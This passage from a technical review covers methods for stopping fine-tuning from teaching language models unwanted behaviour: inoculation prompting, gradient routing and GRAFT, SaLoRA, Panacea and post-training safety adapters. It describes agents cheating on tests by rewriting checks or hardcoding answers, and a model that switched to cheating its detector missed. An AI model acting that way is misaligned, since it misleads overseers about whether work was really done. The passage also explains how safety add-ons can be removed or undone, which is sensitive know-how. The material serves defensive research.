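| Undesired trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean data only |
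|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratified inoculation reduced the undesired trait in every set-up, but the financial model still gave far more harmful advice than one trained on clean data. In all three harmful-advice set-ups, prompts with the same sentence pattern as the inoculation prompt drew the most harmful advice. On broader questions that test for emergent misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 12.6% for the financial data, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine.

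Varying the prompts on the clean examples helped in some set-ups. When the researchers did not repeat the clean examples, the score for capital letters was 31.4 after ordinary inoculation. Adding a single neutral prompt to the clean examples lowered it only to 28.9, while adding varied prompts lowered it to 9.8. For medical advice, varied prompts were no better than a single one.

The undesired behaviour remains in the model. In the capital-letters set-up, the exact inoculation prompt still triggered it, with a score of 90.6, but other direct requests for capitals mostly did not, with a score of 14.0.

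Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways of restricting this remaining access. The first was to replace up to half of the examples under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, which weakened the trigger roughly in proportion to the share replaced. The second was to train the model to misbehave only when the prompt also contained a password, which a provider could delete from users' requests. The financial model gave misaligned answers 76.8% of the time with the correct password, and at most 16.4% of the time when the password was wrong, altered or missing.

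The password did not fully separate the two kinds of behaviour. When the researchers combined it with an ordinary system prompt, the medical model still gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time, compared with 12.2% without the password. They also did not search systematically for prompts that bypass the password, so a determined user might find one.

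## Adapters that collect unwanted behaviour during training

Developers train security vectors and inoculation adapters in advance, on separate examples of the undesired behaviour. They can also attach an empty adapter that learns the behaviour from the fine-tuning data itself. They direct the harmful part of what the model learns into this adapter during fine-tuning, and delete it afterwards. Someone has to mark some of the harmful examples in the data, but may not have to find them all.

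### Choosing where a network learns

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to restrict this. They multiply an example's gradient by a mask as it passes back through the network, so that the example changes only the parameters they have chosen for it. At the output a of a layer, the operation is

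a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where m is the mask and stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The value of a′ is always a, so the model's prediction stays the same. With m = 1 the layer learns from the example as usual, and with m = 0 it learns nothing from it.

The researchers used this method to remove knowledge from small language models. They added new neurons to some layers, trained the model so that mainly the new neurons learned from the marked examples, and then deleted those neurons. They repaired the damage from the deletion with a few more steps of training on other data.

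The researchers tested the procedure on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data. When they marked all of these stories, leaving them out of training gave the most durable removal. When they marked only some, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, because a model trained on filtered data still learns from every story the filter missed. However, gradient routing also worsened performance on all other stories, and the more data they routed, the worse it became.

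In another experiment, the researchers routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of a model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though the researchers had not routed them. Marking a narrow set of examples for routing can therefore collect related material in the same place.

### How GRAFT works

Cloud and colleagues trained their models from scratch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* adapts their approach to fine-tuning an existing model and calls the method GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). The developer freezes the backbone and attaches two new adapters of equal size. The retain adapter serves as a task adapter and stays in the deployed model. The forget adapter collects the undesired behaviour during training, and the developer then deletes that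 adapter.

Both adapters add neurons to the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. Such a layer then computes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x), with g(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where g_R and g_F are the retain and forget adapters, the W matrices are their trainable parameters, and SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. W_down starts at zero, so the adapters have no effect at first. On Qwen3-32B, the two together have about 126 million parameters, or 0.4% of the backbone.

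The researchers also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviours less well. They think this is because two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix add up to a single change in that matrix, so an unmarked example tends to push both adapters in the same direction.

Training uses three kinds of example:

1. On marked examples, both adapters are active, but only the forget adapter learns.
2. On unmarked examples, both adapters are active and both learn.
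3. On "anchor" examples, the forget adapter is off and the retain adapter learns alone.

The gradients for the two adapters are

g_R = (1/N) ∇_R [L(unmarked) + 0 · L(marked) + L(anchor)]

g_F = (1/N) ∇_F [L(unmarked) + 2 · L(marked)]

where L is the total loss on the examples of each kind and N is the number of examples in the batch. The factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without it, marked examples would change the model only about half as much as unmarked ones. In reinforcement learning, that would favour whatever bad behaviour the detector fails to mark.

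Anchor examples train the retain adapter alone, because the deployed model has only that adapter, while all other training uses both. In reinforcement learning, the anchor tasks should offer no way to cheat, or the retain adapter could learn to cheat. The choice of anchors matters less with fixed training data, because the model's behaviour doesn't change what it learns from. Here, the researchers use a random 1% of the unmarked data as anchors.

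The last component is a change to the optimiser, because Adam's rescaling would cancel much of the effect of the factors 0 and 2. GRAFT computes the running average of squared gradients, v, from ḡ, the gradient with both factors set to 1:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ²

The step is still proportional to m/√v. Suppose half the examples are marked, there are no anchors, and each adapter would have a steady gradient of 1 without routing. Routing changes this to 0.5 for the retain adapter and 1.5 for the forget adapter. Ordinary Adam would rescale both gradients to steps of about 1, while the corrected version keeps the steps at 0.5 and 1.5.

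### Fine-tuning on transcripts that contain cheating

The experiment closest to learning from contaminated data used records of AI agents working on a computer. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 331 tasks in programming, system administration and similar fields whose automatic tests an agent can pass without doing the work. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for such shortcuts and obtained 3,632 transcripts with cheating. In 2,243 of these, the agent wrote something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. They also collected 2,352 honest transcripts.

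The GRAFT researchers removed the instruction to cheat before training, so cheating appeared in the data as a normal response to an ordinary task. They trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts from 232 of the tasks and kept the other 99 for testing. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and the researchers marked a random fifth of those. They used the same data to test a frozen inoculation adapter, as described earlier.

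During evaluation, the model had up to 64 turns to complete each task. A solution counted as correct only if it passed the task's own tests and the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, found no cheating. The researchers ran most models four times on each task with ordinary instructions and once with a prompt that told the model to cheat. The cheating rates in the table are approximate, except for the zero. "Perfect filtering" means training only on the honest transcripts, which would require identifying every case of cheating.

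| Training | Cheating, ordinary instructions | Cheating, told to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | below 5% | 30% |
| Perfect filtering | below 5% | 30% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | below 5% | 80% |
| GRAFT | below 5% | 0% |

The model trained with GRAFT never cheated when told to, and it solved about as many tasks correctly as the perfectly filtered model. The researchers read its transcripts and found that it always attempted an honest solution.

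In the control without routing, both adapters learned from all the data. Under ordinary instructions, the resulting model cheated as little as the perfectly filtered model, but when asked to cheat, it did so on about 80% of tasks, far more than the original model. Ordinary instructions had hidden what it had learned about cheating, and deleting an adapter had not removed it. The routed model's better result therefore came from routing.

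GRAFT's result is also lower than perfect filtering's, so it can't be explained just by the model failing to learn from the bad examples. One possible reason is that the forget adapter makes cheating more likely throughout training, which raises the loss on honest transcripts. The retain adapter may learn to counteract this, and its effect would remain after the forget adapter is removed. Preventative steering can move a model away from a trait in a similar way. This explanation is an inference that the paper does not test.

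The researchers point out that a model that won't cheat when told to is disobeying its user. Some users have good reasons to ask, such as a company that might want an agent to look for weaknesses in its own tests. The researchers present the result as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency, not as an example of how an assistant should behave. Models trained with the plain inoculation adapter still showed the undesired trait on request, so the two methods may differ here, although the experiments used different models and behaviours. Because the model is openly told to cheat, the test does not show whether GRAFT leaves hidden triggers.

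With ordinary instructions, the results give little reason to prefer GRAFT. All methods kept cheating below about 5% except direct fine-tuning and training on all the unmarked data, which removes only the cheating that someone has found. The control without routing also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. When told to cheat, the GRAFT model did so in none of 99 tasks, which suggests a true rate below about 4%. Each method's result comes from a single training run.

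### Cheating during reinforcement learning

The researchers also tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in a setting where the model could discover cheating on its own. They used a number game from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), in which the model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and returns a second file with the test that checks the answer. It gets the reward whenever the test passes, so it can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the problem.

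Khalifa and colleagues designed the game to study how contaminated data leads to cheating later. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, Qwen3-8B did not learn to cheat. They then fine-tuned it first on about 15,600 solutions from another model, 1.2% of which involved cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, it cheated more than 96% of the time. A small amount of contamination that has little visible effect at first can therefore lead to frequent cheating once later training rewards it.

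The GRAFT researchers repeated the contaminated fine-tuning, which left Qwen3-8B cheating on 4.7% of problems, and then began reinforcement learning. Their detector recognised only one kind of cheating. With both adapters attached, the trained model cheated in that way on up to 38% of problems. After they deleted the forget adapter, cheating of any kind fell to 1.6% on average over eight runs. On a version of the game that allows no cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. An appendix reports a larger gain in task performance, from 60.2% to 79.2%.

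The control without routing learned the game equally well but still cheated on about 22% of problems. Training with no defence led to cheating on most problems, and two of its three runs collapsed. Penalising the answers that the detector flagged eliminated the cheating it could recognise, but the model switched to another kind about 26% of the time. A developer who tested that model with the same detector would have thought it honest. GRAFT avoids giving the model an incentive to evade the detector, because the detector affects only where the model learns, not which answers earn a reward.

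Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and models trained with them solved fewer problems than models trained with GRAFT. But when only half of the problems allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures.

The forget adapter sometimes learned something broader than the cheating in its training. With both adapters attached, the model cheated on 39.6% of programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly wrote the expected answers directly into its program, a form of cheating that is impossible in the number game. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the cheating hardly carried over, and deleting the adapter made the model 3 to 7 points worse at the task.

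Anchor training made no clear difference in the number game. It mattered more in six toy tasks with SmolLM2, a model of 135 million parameters. Without anchors, performance after deletion fell to nearly zero in two of the tasks and below the starting model's in another.

### Why unmarked examples may go the same way

GRAFT would be of little use if the retain adapter learned the undesired behaviour from unmarked examples. Cloud and colleagues proposed an effect called absorption to explain why this may not happen. Marked examples first create features in the chosen part of the network that are useful for a wider class of examples. These features also reduce the prediction error on related unmarked examples. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less of the behaviour.

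This works only if both adapters are active on unmarked examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives each type of data its own module and switches the others off. DEMix removed the tree stories only when all of them were marked, because the module for marked stories was inactive when the model predicted unmarked ones.

The formula for GRAFT's adapters suggests how the forget adapter could also take a larger share of each update. The layer adds the two adapters' outputs, so both receive the same error signal. Each adapter's gradient for the matrix W_down is that signal multiplied by the activity of the adapter's neurons. Suppose that on an unmarked case of cheating, the forget adapter has one neuron with an activity of 3 and the retain adapter has one with an activity of 1. The forget adapter's gradient is then three times as large. Its effect on the output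 is nine times as large, or 90% of the total change, because the changed weight is multiplied by the neuron's activity again. This example assumes plain gradient descent and considers only W_down. Adam would alter the proportions.

The best evidence for absorption comes from language models trained from scratch. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and used a form of gradient routing to remove its ability in Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unmarked. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unmarked amount. With 40% of the Spanish unmarked, the figure was still at most 2%. They also measured the gradients directly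 and found that unmarked Spanish text mainly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish. In a larger experiment, which removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method lost the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar advantage in an 800-million-parameter model with removable modules for subjects such as virology. They measured the model's remaining knowledge of a removed subject as the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same performance. With half of the labels missing, this fraction was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for both data filtering and LoRA adapters. With complete labels, the three methods did about equally well. Roland and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to absorption but have not tested that directly, and they don't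 know how later instruction tuning would affect the separation.

The evidence for absorption in GRAFT is weak. In exploratory tests on the toy tasks, the researchers did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. The researchers suggest two other effects that could protect the retain adapter. The first also occurs in security vectors. If the forget adapter already makes unmarked cheating likely, those examples produce smaller updates. This may not be the whole explanation, because GRAFT did better than a frozen inoculation adapter on the transcripts. The second effect occurs only in reinforcement learning. A model that already earns its reward through one kind of cheating gains little from another, so it rarely tries other kinds and has little chance to learn them.

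This approach works only if what the forget adapter learns from marked cases also applies to unmarked ones. In one toy task, the researchers changed which kind of cheating the detector could recognise, and the final model cheated about 60% of the time. Unmarked honest examples train both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful learning. In reinforcement learning, a model that cheats on every attempt never produces an honest solution to learn from, and GRAFT can't correct this because it leaves the rewards unchanged.

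### Labels or separate examples

A pre-trained add-on requires examples of the undesired behaviour, but the provider doesn't have to inspect the user's data. GRAFT needs labels on some of the training data, so the provider has to run a detector or pay people to check a sample. The advantage is that the forget adapter learns from the behaviour in that data, which may differ from what the provider would have collected in advance.

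The method can work with modest amounts of labelling. Judging by the size of the dataset, the transcript experiment used about 300 marked transcripts, more than are typically needed to train a security vector but far fewer than Riché and colleagues used for an inoculation adapter. In the toy tasks, GRAFT often reduced cheating substantially even when the detector marked only a tenth of the cases it could recognise, though the models often learned the intended task less well than with a reward penalty.

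In practice, the two requirements overlap, since GRAFT and the inoculation adapter both used the same marked transcripts. A developer with a separate collection of bad examples could presumably also mark them and add them to the training data, although the paper does not try this.

Which examples get marked may matter more than how many. The GRAFT researchers chose the marked transcripts at random, so they were typical of the unmarked ones. A real detector tends to catch the obvious cases and miss whole categories, and the forget adapter would then have to generalise from the obvious cases to the missed ones. The reinforcement-learning experiments included such gaps, but only with simple, rule-based detectors. Roland and colleagues also removed labels at random, and list errors that depend on the content of the data as a question for future research.

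## Add-ons that preserve or restore safe behaviour

Some add-ons preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning, and others restore them afterwards. Both kinds stay in the deployed model, so it never has to work without a part it was trained with, whereas a model trained with a security vector has to work once the vector is removed.

### How SaLoRA restricts the task adapter

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) first trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the activations inside Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they could see what fine-tuning damages. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifier was more than 10% less accurate at every layer. They concluded that fine-tuning had changed the activations that normally lead to a refusal.

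SaLoRA keeps the task adapter from writing to the parts of a layer's output that matter most for refusals. To find them, the researchers run about 300 harmful requests with safe answers through the original model and record each layer's outputs. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, gives the 32 directions that account for most of these outputs. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the fixed safety module is

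C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by C deletes the part that lies along the protected directions and keeps the rest. If a layer had only two outputs and the first were protected, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The layer now computes

h = W′x + CBAx

where B and A are the task adapter's matrices and W′ is the frozen weight matrix, slightly adjusted as explained below. Along the protected directions, the output is always what the original layer would have produced from the same input. But the input itself can change, because earlier layers have adapters too.

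The module also blocks part of every gradient, which makes the task harder to learn. The researchers compensate with a different initialisation. Instead of LoRA's usual random values and zeros, SaLoRA starts from the strongest components of the original weight matrix, limited to the directions most active on a small sample of the user's data. To keep the model's initial behaviour unchanged, the researchers subtract this starting contribution from the frozen matrix:

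W′ = W − CB₀A₀

Without this initialisation, SaLoRA learned commonsense reasoning less well than ordinary LoRA. After training, the researchers multiply C into B, so the module takes up no extra space. But they also have to save the adapter's starting matrices, which doubles the file size.

SaLoRA worked well on harmless data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 23.7% of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. For Mistral-7B, the rate was 47.8% before fine-tuning, 82.5% after ordinary LoRA and 31.7% after SaLoRA. When Llama-2 was trained on commonsense questions with adapters of the same rank, its average accuracy was 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with ordinary LoRA. However, the requests used to build the safety module and those used to test it both came from AdvBench, so the results are weak evidence of how well it handles other kinds of request.

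### What happens with harmful data

Li, Liu and colleagues tested SaLoRA by fine-tuning models on data with and without harmful examples. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the fine-tuned models failed to refuse.

| Model | Training data | Ordinary LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmless | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmless | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% harmful | 96% | 84% |
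| Qwen3-4B | 5% harmful | 94% | 88% |

SaLoRA preserved safety well when the fine-tuning data was harmless, but ordinary LoRA did too, so there was little damage to prevent. When 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful, SaLoRA left the models almost as compliant with harmful requests as they would have been without it.

This may be because protecting 32 directions in a layer with 4,096 outputs leaves 4,064 in which the adapter can still learn. Harmless data weakens refusals only as a side effect, and blocking a few important directions may be enough to prevent that. Harmful examples reward compliance directly, so training can still produce it through the unprotected directions. This explanation is an inference, but when Lee and colleagues froze layers of Llama that mattered for refusals, the damage similarly moved to layers above the frozen ones.

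Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a different failure of SaLoRA in *Panacea*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics with 10 to 20% harmful data. Only about 1% of the SaLoRA model's answers to harmful instructions were harmful, but its accuracy on the mathematics was just 2 to 4%, compared with 15 to 16% after direct fine-tuning. The low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence of protection, because a model this inaccurate may be too damaged to give a useful harmful answer.

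A later method, GuardSpace, restricts the adapter's inputs as well. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) freeze the components of each weight matrix that respond most to harmful requests, and build the adapter from the components that respond least. They also place a projector P in front of the adapter BA, so that it contributes BAPx for an input x. P removes every direction found in the activations from a sample of harmful requests, so the adapter contributes nothing on those requests, whatever it has learned. A new harmful request gets the same protection only if its activations lie in the same directions.

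When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on school mathematics, its average harmful score was 3.6% with GuardSpace, compared with 14.4% with AsFT, the best earlier method in the comparison. Accuracy was also higher with GuardSpace, at 28.0% compared with 26.0%.

### Panacea adds a weight change after training

Wang, Huang and colleagues doubted that a defence applied before fine-tuning could last. In their tests, representation noising and a similar method only slowed the learning of harmful behaviour. They therefore tried repairing the model after fine-tuning. Their first, crude attempt was to add random noise to the weights of a model fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful.

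Noise reduced the share of harmful answers, and stronger noise reduced it further, but noise also made the model worse at its task. At the highest of four noise levels, accuracy on school mathematics fell to 0.7%. The researchers then looked for a change of limited size that would disrupt harmful answers more selectively.

Their method, Panacea, solves

max over w of max over ε of [ λ(h(w + ε) − h(w)) − g(w) ], subject to ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

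Here w denotes the trained parameters and ε the change added to them at the end. The loss on the user's data is g, and the loss on the provider's separate set of harmful examples is h. The constant ρ limits the size of ε, and λ sets how much the harmful loss counts. The inner maximisation finds the change that most increases the harmful loss. The outer optimisation trains the model to do well on the user's data and to be easy to disrupt in this way.

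The inner problem has a simple approximate solution. For a small change, the harmful loss is roughly

h(w + ε) ≈ h(w) + εᵀ∇h(w)

The last term can't exceed ρ‖∇h(w)‖, and it reaches that value when ε has the greatest allowed length and points along the gradient:

ε = ρ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

For example, if the gradient were (3, 4) and ρ were 1, ε would be (0.6, 0.8) and the loss would rise by about 5. An ordinary training step moves in the opposite direction, to lower the loss.

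Panacea recalculates ε at every step of fine-tuning and updates the parameters by

w ← w + η[ λ(∇h(w + ε) − ∇h(w)) − ∇g(w) ]

where η is the learning rate. After the last step, the provider adds the latest ε to the weights and deploys the result.

The researchers safety-trained the base version of Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of school mathematics and harmful data in varying proportions. A moderation model classified its answers to 1,000 harmful instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers classified as harmful and the accuracy on mathematics.

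| Harmful share of data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, direct fine-tuning | 5.2 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 40.3 |
| Harmful answers, Panacea | 1.8 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 19.1 |
| Accuracy, direct fine-tuning | 16.4 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Accuracy, Panacea | 15.0 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The paper claims that Panacea reduces the rate of harmful answers by "up to 21.2%". This is the difference between the two averages in the table, so it means 21.2 percentage points, or a relative reduction of about 53%. Accuracy was about the same with both methods. But harmful answers were still common with Panacea, and their rate reached 65.5% when half of the data was harmful.

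Panacea also reduced harm on other models, from 37.8% to 10.7% on Gemma-2-9B and from 12.5% to 5.2% on Qwen2-7B. It was less effective on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the harm rate fell from 47.2% to 35.7% and accuracy also dropped, from 20.0% to 17.2%.

Almost all of Panacea's benefit comes from adding ε at the end. Without that step, the model gave harmful answers 44.3% of the time, close to the 45.8% after direct fine-tuning. The model therefore learns the harmful behaviour, and ε suppresses it. Simply training the model to have a high loss on harmful data worked much worse than Panacea. At best, the model still gave harmful answers 39.1% of the time, and putting more weight on that loss left it unable to write meaningful text.

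Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, later tested Panacea on newer models and found a smaller benefit. On Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, Panacea lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 11.5% to 5.2%, but also lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 89.3%. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the rate only from 49.4% to 37.9%. After fine-tuning on general instructions, Llama-3.1 gave harmful answers more often with Panacea (8.1%) than with no defence (4.7%).

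### Panacea and security vectors

Wang, Huang and colleagues noticed the similarity between their method, Panacea, and Zhou and colleagues' security vectors only while preparing the final version of their paper. In both methods, the harmful loss is low during fine-tuning, and a later change to the weights raises it. With security vectors, that change is removing the adapter. Wang, Huang and colleagues object that removing the adapter isn't guaranteed to raise the harmful loss as much as possible, whereas Panacea chooses its change for that purpose.

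The objection is correct but matters little when a security vector works as intended. Removing the adapter leaves a model that refuses about as reliably as it did before fine-tuning, so the harmful loss doesn't need to rise further. Maximizing that loss isn't a good goal in itself either, because a model that writes nonsense also has a very high loss on harmful answers, as the experiment with random noise suggests.

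Panacea's guarantee holds only approximately, for changes up to a chosen size, and for the provider's harmful examples. The final ε comes from a single batch of those examples. A high loss on their answers also doesn't ensure that the model will refuse a new harmful request.

The objection is stronger when the adapter fails to protect the backbone, as it did at high learning rates in the retest by Rosati and colleagues. Removing the adapter can't undo what the backbone has learned, but a change like Panacea's might suppress some of it. A provider could remove the security vector and then add a small ε, though neither paper tests this.

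The Panacea paper doesn't compare Panacea with security vectors experimentally, but results from separate papers give some reason to prefer security vectors when much of the data is harmful. In tests by Ham and colleagues, the harmful rate with a security vector hardly changed as the share of harmful data grew, whereas Panacea's rose steadily in separate tests. However, the two sets of tests used different models and training settings.

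### Safety adapters added after training

A provider can also train a safety adapter once and attach it to models after customers have fine-tuned them. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) did this in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to produce a "red flag" token whenever it was writing something harmful, while penalising other changes to its output, and stored the learned behaviour in a LoRA adapter.

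To test the adapter, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on about 100 harmful examples and then attached the adapter. The provider watches the probability of the red-flag token and blocks the answer if that probability passes a threshold. The adapter doesn't make the model itself refuse, so the method works only if the provider controls what reaches the user. The method restored much of the protection, but lowering the threshold also blocked more harmless answers. Adapters trained to produce the token only at the start of an answer did much worse.

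The adapter had little effect on a harmless skill learned in fine-tuning. Accuracy on school mathematics was 61.0% without it and 62.2% with it. Adding the adapter twice, which the researchers tried to strengthen the protection, lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, taught refusals directly by training a LoRA adapter on 4,000 harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training (jailbreaks), each paired with a refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the MMLU score fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Training all the model's parameters on the same data stopped slightly more jailbreaks but reduced the MMLU score to 9.3, partly because the model refused harmless requests. On Mistral-7B, the adapter lowered the MMLU score by about three points.

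The researchers think the adapter does little damage because it responds to different input directions than the original weights do. On a measure of overlap between the two sets of directions, adapters typically scored below 0.1, while full training generally scored above 0.4. These experiments show that a separate safety adapter can cause little loss of ability, but they tested resistance to jailbreaks, not whether such an adapter can repair a model after harmful fine-tuning.

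In SLDR, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues measure how much each layer of the original model strengthens or weakens refusals, and pick the layer with the strongest effect in each direction. After the customer fine-tunes the model, they train a recovery adapter on those two layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. When a user sends a request, the system compares the request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and switches the adapter on only if the request looks more like the harmful ones.

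In the sentiment task on Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 11.5% to 0.08% with almost no loss of accuracy. The rate stayed near zero even when 90% of the training data was harmful. For comparison, the researchers tried the repair that trains a model on one well-chosen refusal. It lowered the rate to 4.1%, whereas its inventors had reported complete recovery on Llama 3 8B.

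SLDR preserves task performance because most requests go to the fine-tuned model without repair. That model still has its harmful behaviour, so the system has no protection against harmful requests that it misclassifies as harmless.

Other repairs edit the customer's adapter after training. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's weights before and after safety training to estimate which directions matter for safety, then shrinks the parts of the adapter that fit those directions poorly. Lee and colleagues restored refusals on four models by removing the two strongest components of the weight change. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the repair became less effective after ordinary changes to the training settings and failed against an attack designed to defeat it.

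### Comparing the costs

The table compares what each method requires, what it leaves in the deployed model, and how much data the main experiments used.

| Method | Data the provider needs | When it acts | What stays in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vector | 100 harmful answers, 200 general prompts | During fine-tuning | Nothing |
| SaLoRA | About 300 harmful requests with safe answers, a sample of the user's data | During fine-tuning | The restriction, merged into the task adapter |
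| Panacea | 1,000 harmful answers | Computed during fine-tuning, added afterwards | The weight change |
| Red-flag adapter | Harmful requests with harmful answers, 5,000 harmless prompts | After fine-tuning | The adapter, with a filter on the output |
| SLDR | 100 harmful requests with safe answers, two sets of reference prompts | After fine-tuning | The adapter and the system that switches it on |

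These add-ons need modest amounts of data, and a provider can reuse most of it for many customers. The exception is SaLoRA's initialisation, which depends on the user's task. SLDR trains a new recovery adapter for each fine-tuned model, but a security vector or red-flag adapter needs training only once for each original model, as long as it works on every customer's data.

These add-ons also take little extra computing time. Preparing SaLoRA took 0.12 hours before a fine-tuning run of about three hours. Panacea calculates two extra gradients at every step, which lengthened fine-tuning from 0.17 to 0.42 hours.

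What stays in the model matters most if the customer receives the weights. Someone who has the model from before Panacea's last step, or who knows ε, can undo the repair by subtraction. Detaching SLDR's adapter brings back the harmful model, and the red-flag adapter does nothing if the customer runs the model without the filter. These three methods therefore suit a provider that runs the model on its own machines. SaLoRA's restriction is harder to remove because it shaped everything the task adapter learned. A security vector leaves the customer no protective part to remove, although further training on harmful data could still undo the model's refusals.
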